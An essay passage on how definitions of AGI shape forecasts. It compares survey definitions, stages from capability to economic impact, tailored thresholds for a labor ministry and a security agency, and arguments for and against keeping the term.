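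The review mostly uses "AGI" for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. This definition is similar to the one in OpenAI's charter but easier to meet, because the charter requires systems to *outperform* people. The review also wrongly attributes Müller and Bostrom's wording for high-level machine intelligence to the later survey by Grace and colleagues, which set a much stricter standard. Language models drafted most of the review's text and its human authors checked it, but people also confuse these definitions.

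Most usefully, it separates three events. First, a capability exists, perhaps only inside the company that built it. Then people put it into widely used products. Finally, it measurably changes the economy, security or society. A forecaster who predicts "AGI by 2030" and another who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

The gaps between the stages are hard to predict. American factories began adopting electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across whole sectors. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganizing a factory, so its fast adoption doesn't show that the economic effects will be quick.

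The review concludes that definitions explain some of the disagreement about AGI but not all of it. The survey dates for high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor were 69 years apart, so the choice of definition affects the forecast. But the review points out that people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

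A better test is a question whose meaning hardly anyone disputes, so that different forecasts reflect disagreement about AI rather than about definitions. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040. A quarter of them gave it at least 81%, and another quarter gave it 30% or less.

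The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, and Alpöge and Claude proved it about a year after the survey came out. The proof clearly favors the optimists on this question, even though Alpöge helped, whereas no comparable event has settled who was right about AGI.

### A labor ministry and a security agency

In Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, there are two definitions for people with different worries. One is for people interested in the job market and the other for people worried about losing control of AI. They would suit a labor ministry and a security agency well:

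| | Labor ministry | Security agency |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 70% of occupations | A few sensitive ones, such as AI research, computer security and intelligence analysis |
| Human standard | The median worker | The 90th percentile in each job |
| Time to train the machine | 12 months | One month |
| Cost | The same as a person | Any |

Suppose officials from both read the evidence from November 2026. They learn that METR's longest time horizon is 27 hours, that agents complete nearly half of OpenAI's mid-length research tasks, and that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. They also learn from *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) that the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

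The ministry can reasonably conclude that its threshold is some way off. Language models can't do the physical work that many occupations involve, and an agent at $23,000 a day costs far more than a clerk. The ministry can also watch vacancies and wages, which should start to change before machines can replace workers in 70% of occupations. It shouldn't wait for 70% to act, because retraining people takes years.

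High cost offers the security agency little reassurance, because a hostile government might be willing to pay $23,000 a day for an excellent hacker. The agency also can't wait for a product launch, because a company, or someone who stole its model, may have a dangerous capability before the public hears of it. RAND's review similarly recommends basing security measures on what systems can do, and labor policy on observed economic effects.

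The agency still has to choose its measure carefully. The review suggests planners rethink their assumptions once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks. If that means 80 hours of work at 50% reliability, and METR's trend continues, the best models would reach that level around May 2027. With a starting horizon of about three hours, as on OpenAI's own work, and the same growth rate, they would reach it around April 2028. Naam thinks progress is slower on real work than on benchmarks, which would make the date later still.

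If the ministry and the agency both had to use "AGI", they would waste time arguing about whether it had arrived. With separate definitions, they can agree on all the evidence and still act at different times.

### Whether to stop forecasting AGI

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, argues that the term "AGI" creates a false impression that researchers agree on a goal. The paper also warns of "generality debt", which builds up when people promise a general system and put off deciding what it is for. It recommends that AI researchers set specific goals, accept that many goals are worthwhile, and involve more kinds of people in choosing them. A hospital, for example, can aim to miss fewer cancers and later check whether it did.

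Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to spread gradually like earlier technologies, object to treating AGI as an event. In their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that no capability threshold will produce sudden effects, because businesses and governments need a long time to adapt. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose success was obvious once it exploded. They say that if a company announced AGI tomorrow, it wouldn't be clear what anyone should do differently.

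This is a strong argument about the economy, and the slow spread of electricity supports it. It is weaker for AI research, because an AI company can start using a new model on the day it finishes training, without waiting for customers or regulators. The doubling of progress at Anthropic happened within a year, before most businesses had reorganized anything. But that supports forecasting the automation of AI research specifically, which doesn't require AI to be good at everything.

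There is still a case for keeping the term AGI. Security officials can list the dangerous abilities they already know about, but a system that learns new tasks easily may develop one that isn't on the list. That is a reason to track generality, and it is close to why Bostrom and Yudkowsky cared about it. Companies, contracts and laws also use the term, so people have to discuss it if they want to hold anyone to promises that depend on it.

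Replacing the term doesn't necessarily help either, because people still quote forecast dates without the definitions behind them. "High-level machine intelligence" was only a few years old when AI Impacts changed its meaning, and even a careful review now confuses the two versions. "Transformative AI" has had similar trouble.

The sensible compromise is to keep "AGI" as the name of a subject, like "climate change", rather than an event with a date. Forecasts can then be about specific events that people can check, such as warming passing 2°C in the case of climate.

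### What a forecaster gains or loses with Bostrom's wording

Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence has barely aged, because "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" doesn't depend on wages, a defunct contest or a set of software tasks. Forecasters who use it can also compare their forecast with Bostrom's own from 2008. But the event it describes comes too late to be a useful warning. The labor ministry would probably have faced mass unemployment before then, and the security agency would have missed its chance to prepare.

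Bostrom and Yudkowsky's description of AGI has the opposite problem. On a looser reading, the leading models already qualify, so there is nothing left to forecast. On a stricter reading, someone has to decide which shortcomings are "critical", and the chapter gives no criteria for doing so.

Müller and Bostrom's definition of high-level machine intelligence is the best of the three for forecasting because it concerns jobs, which people understand, and allows comparison with the 2012–13 survey. It needs numerical thresholds, though, and Muehlhauser supplied some. His general version requires a machine to match the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations on the US government's list, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the cost.

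The cost limit is high enough to make the definition almost purely about capability, so falling prices don't change the answer. It does sound absurd, since a machine that replaced an $80,000 accountant could cost $800 million a year. The 95% requirement is more questionable. Muehlhauser points out that by the time a machine can do the last required occupation, it will probably be vastly better than people at many of the others. A forecaster could deal with this by giving dates for 50%, 70% and 95% of occupations.

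Adding these numbers makes comparison with the original survey less exact, because its respondents may have had a different "most" in mind. The numbers are still worth adding, because someone could check a forecast for 70% of listed occupations at the median worker's standard and see from the list which jobs AI could not yet do.
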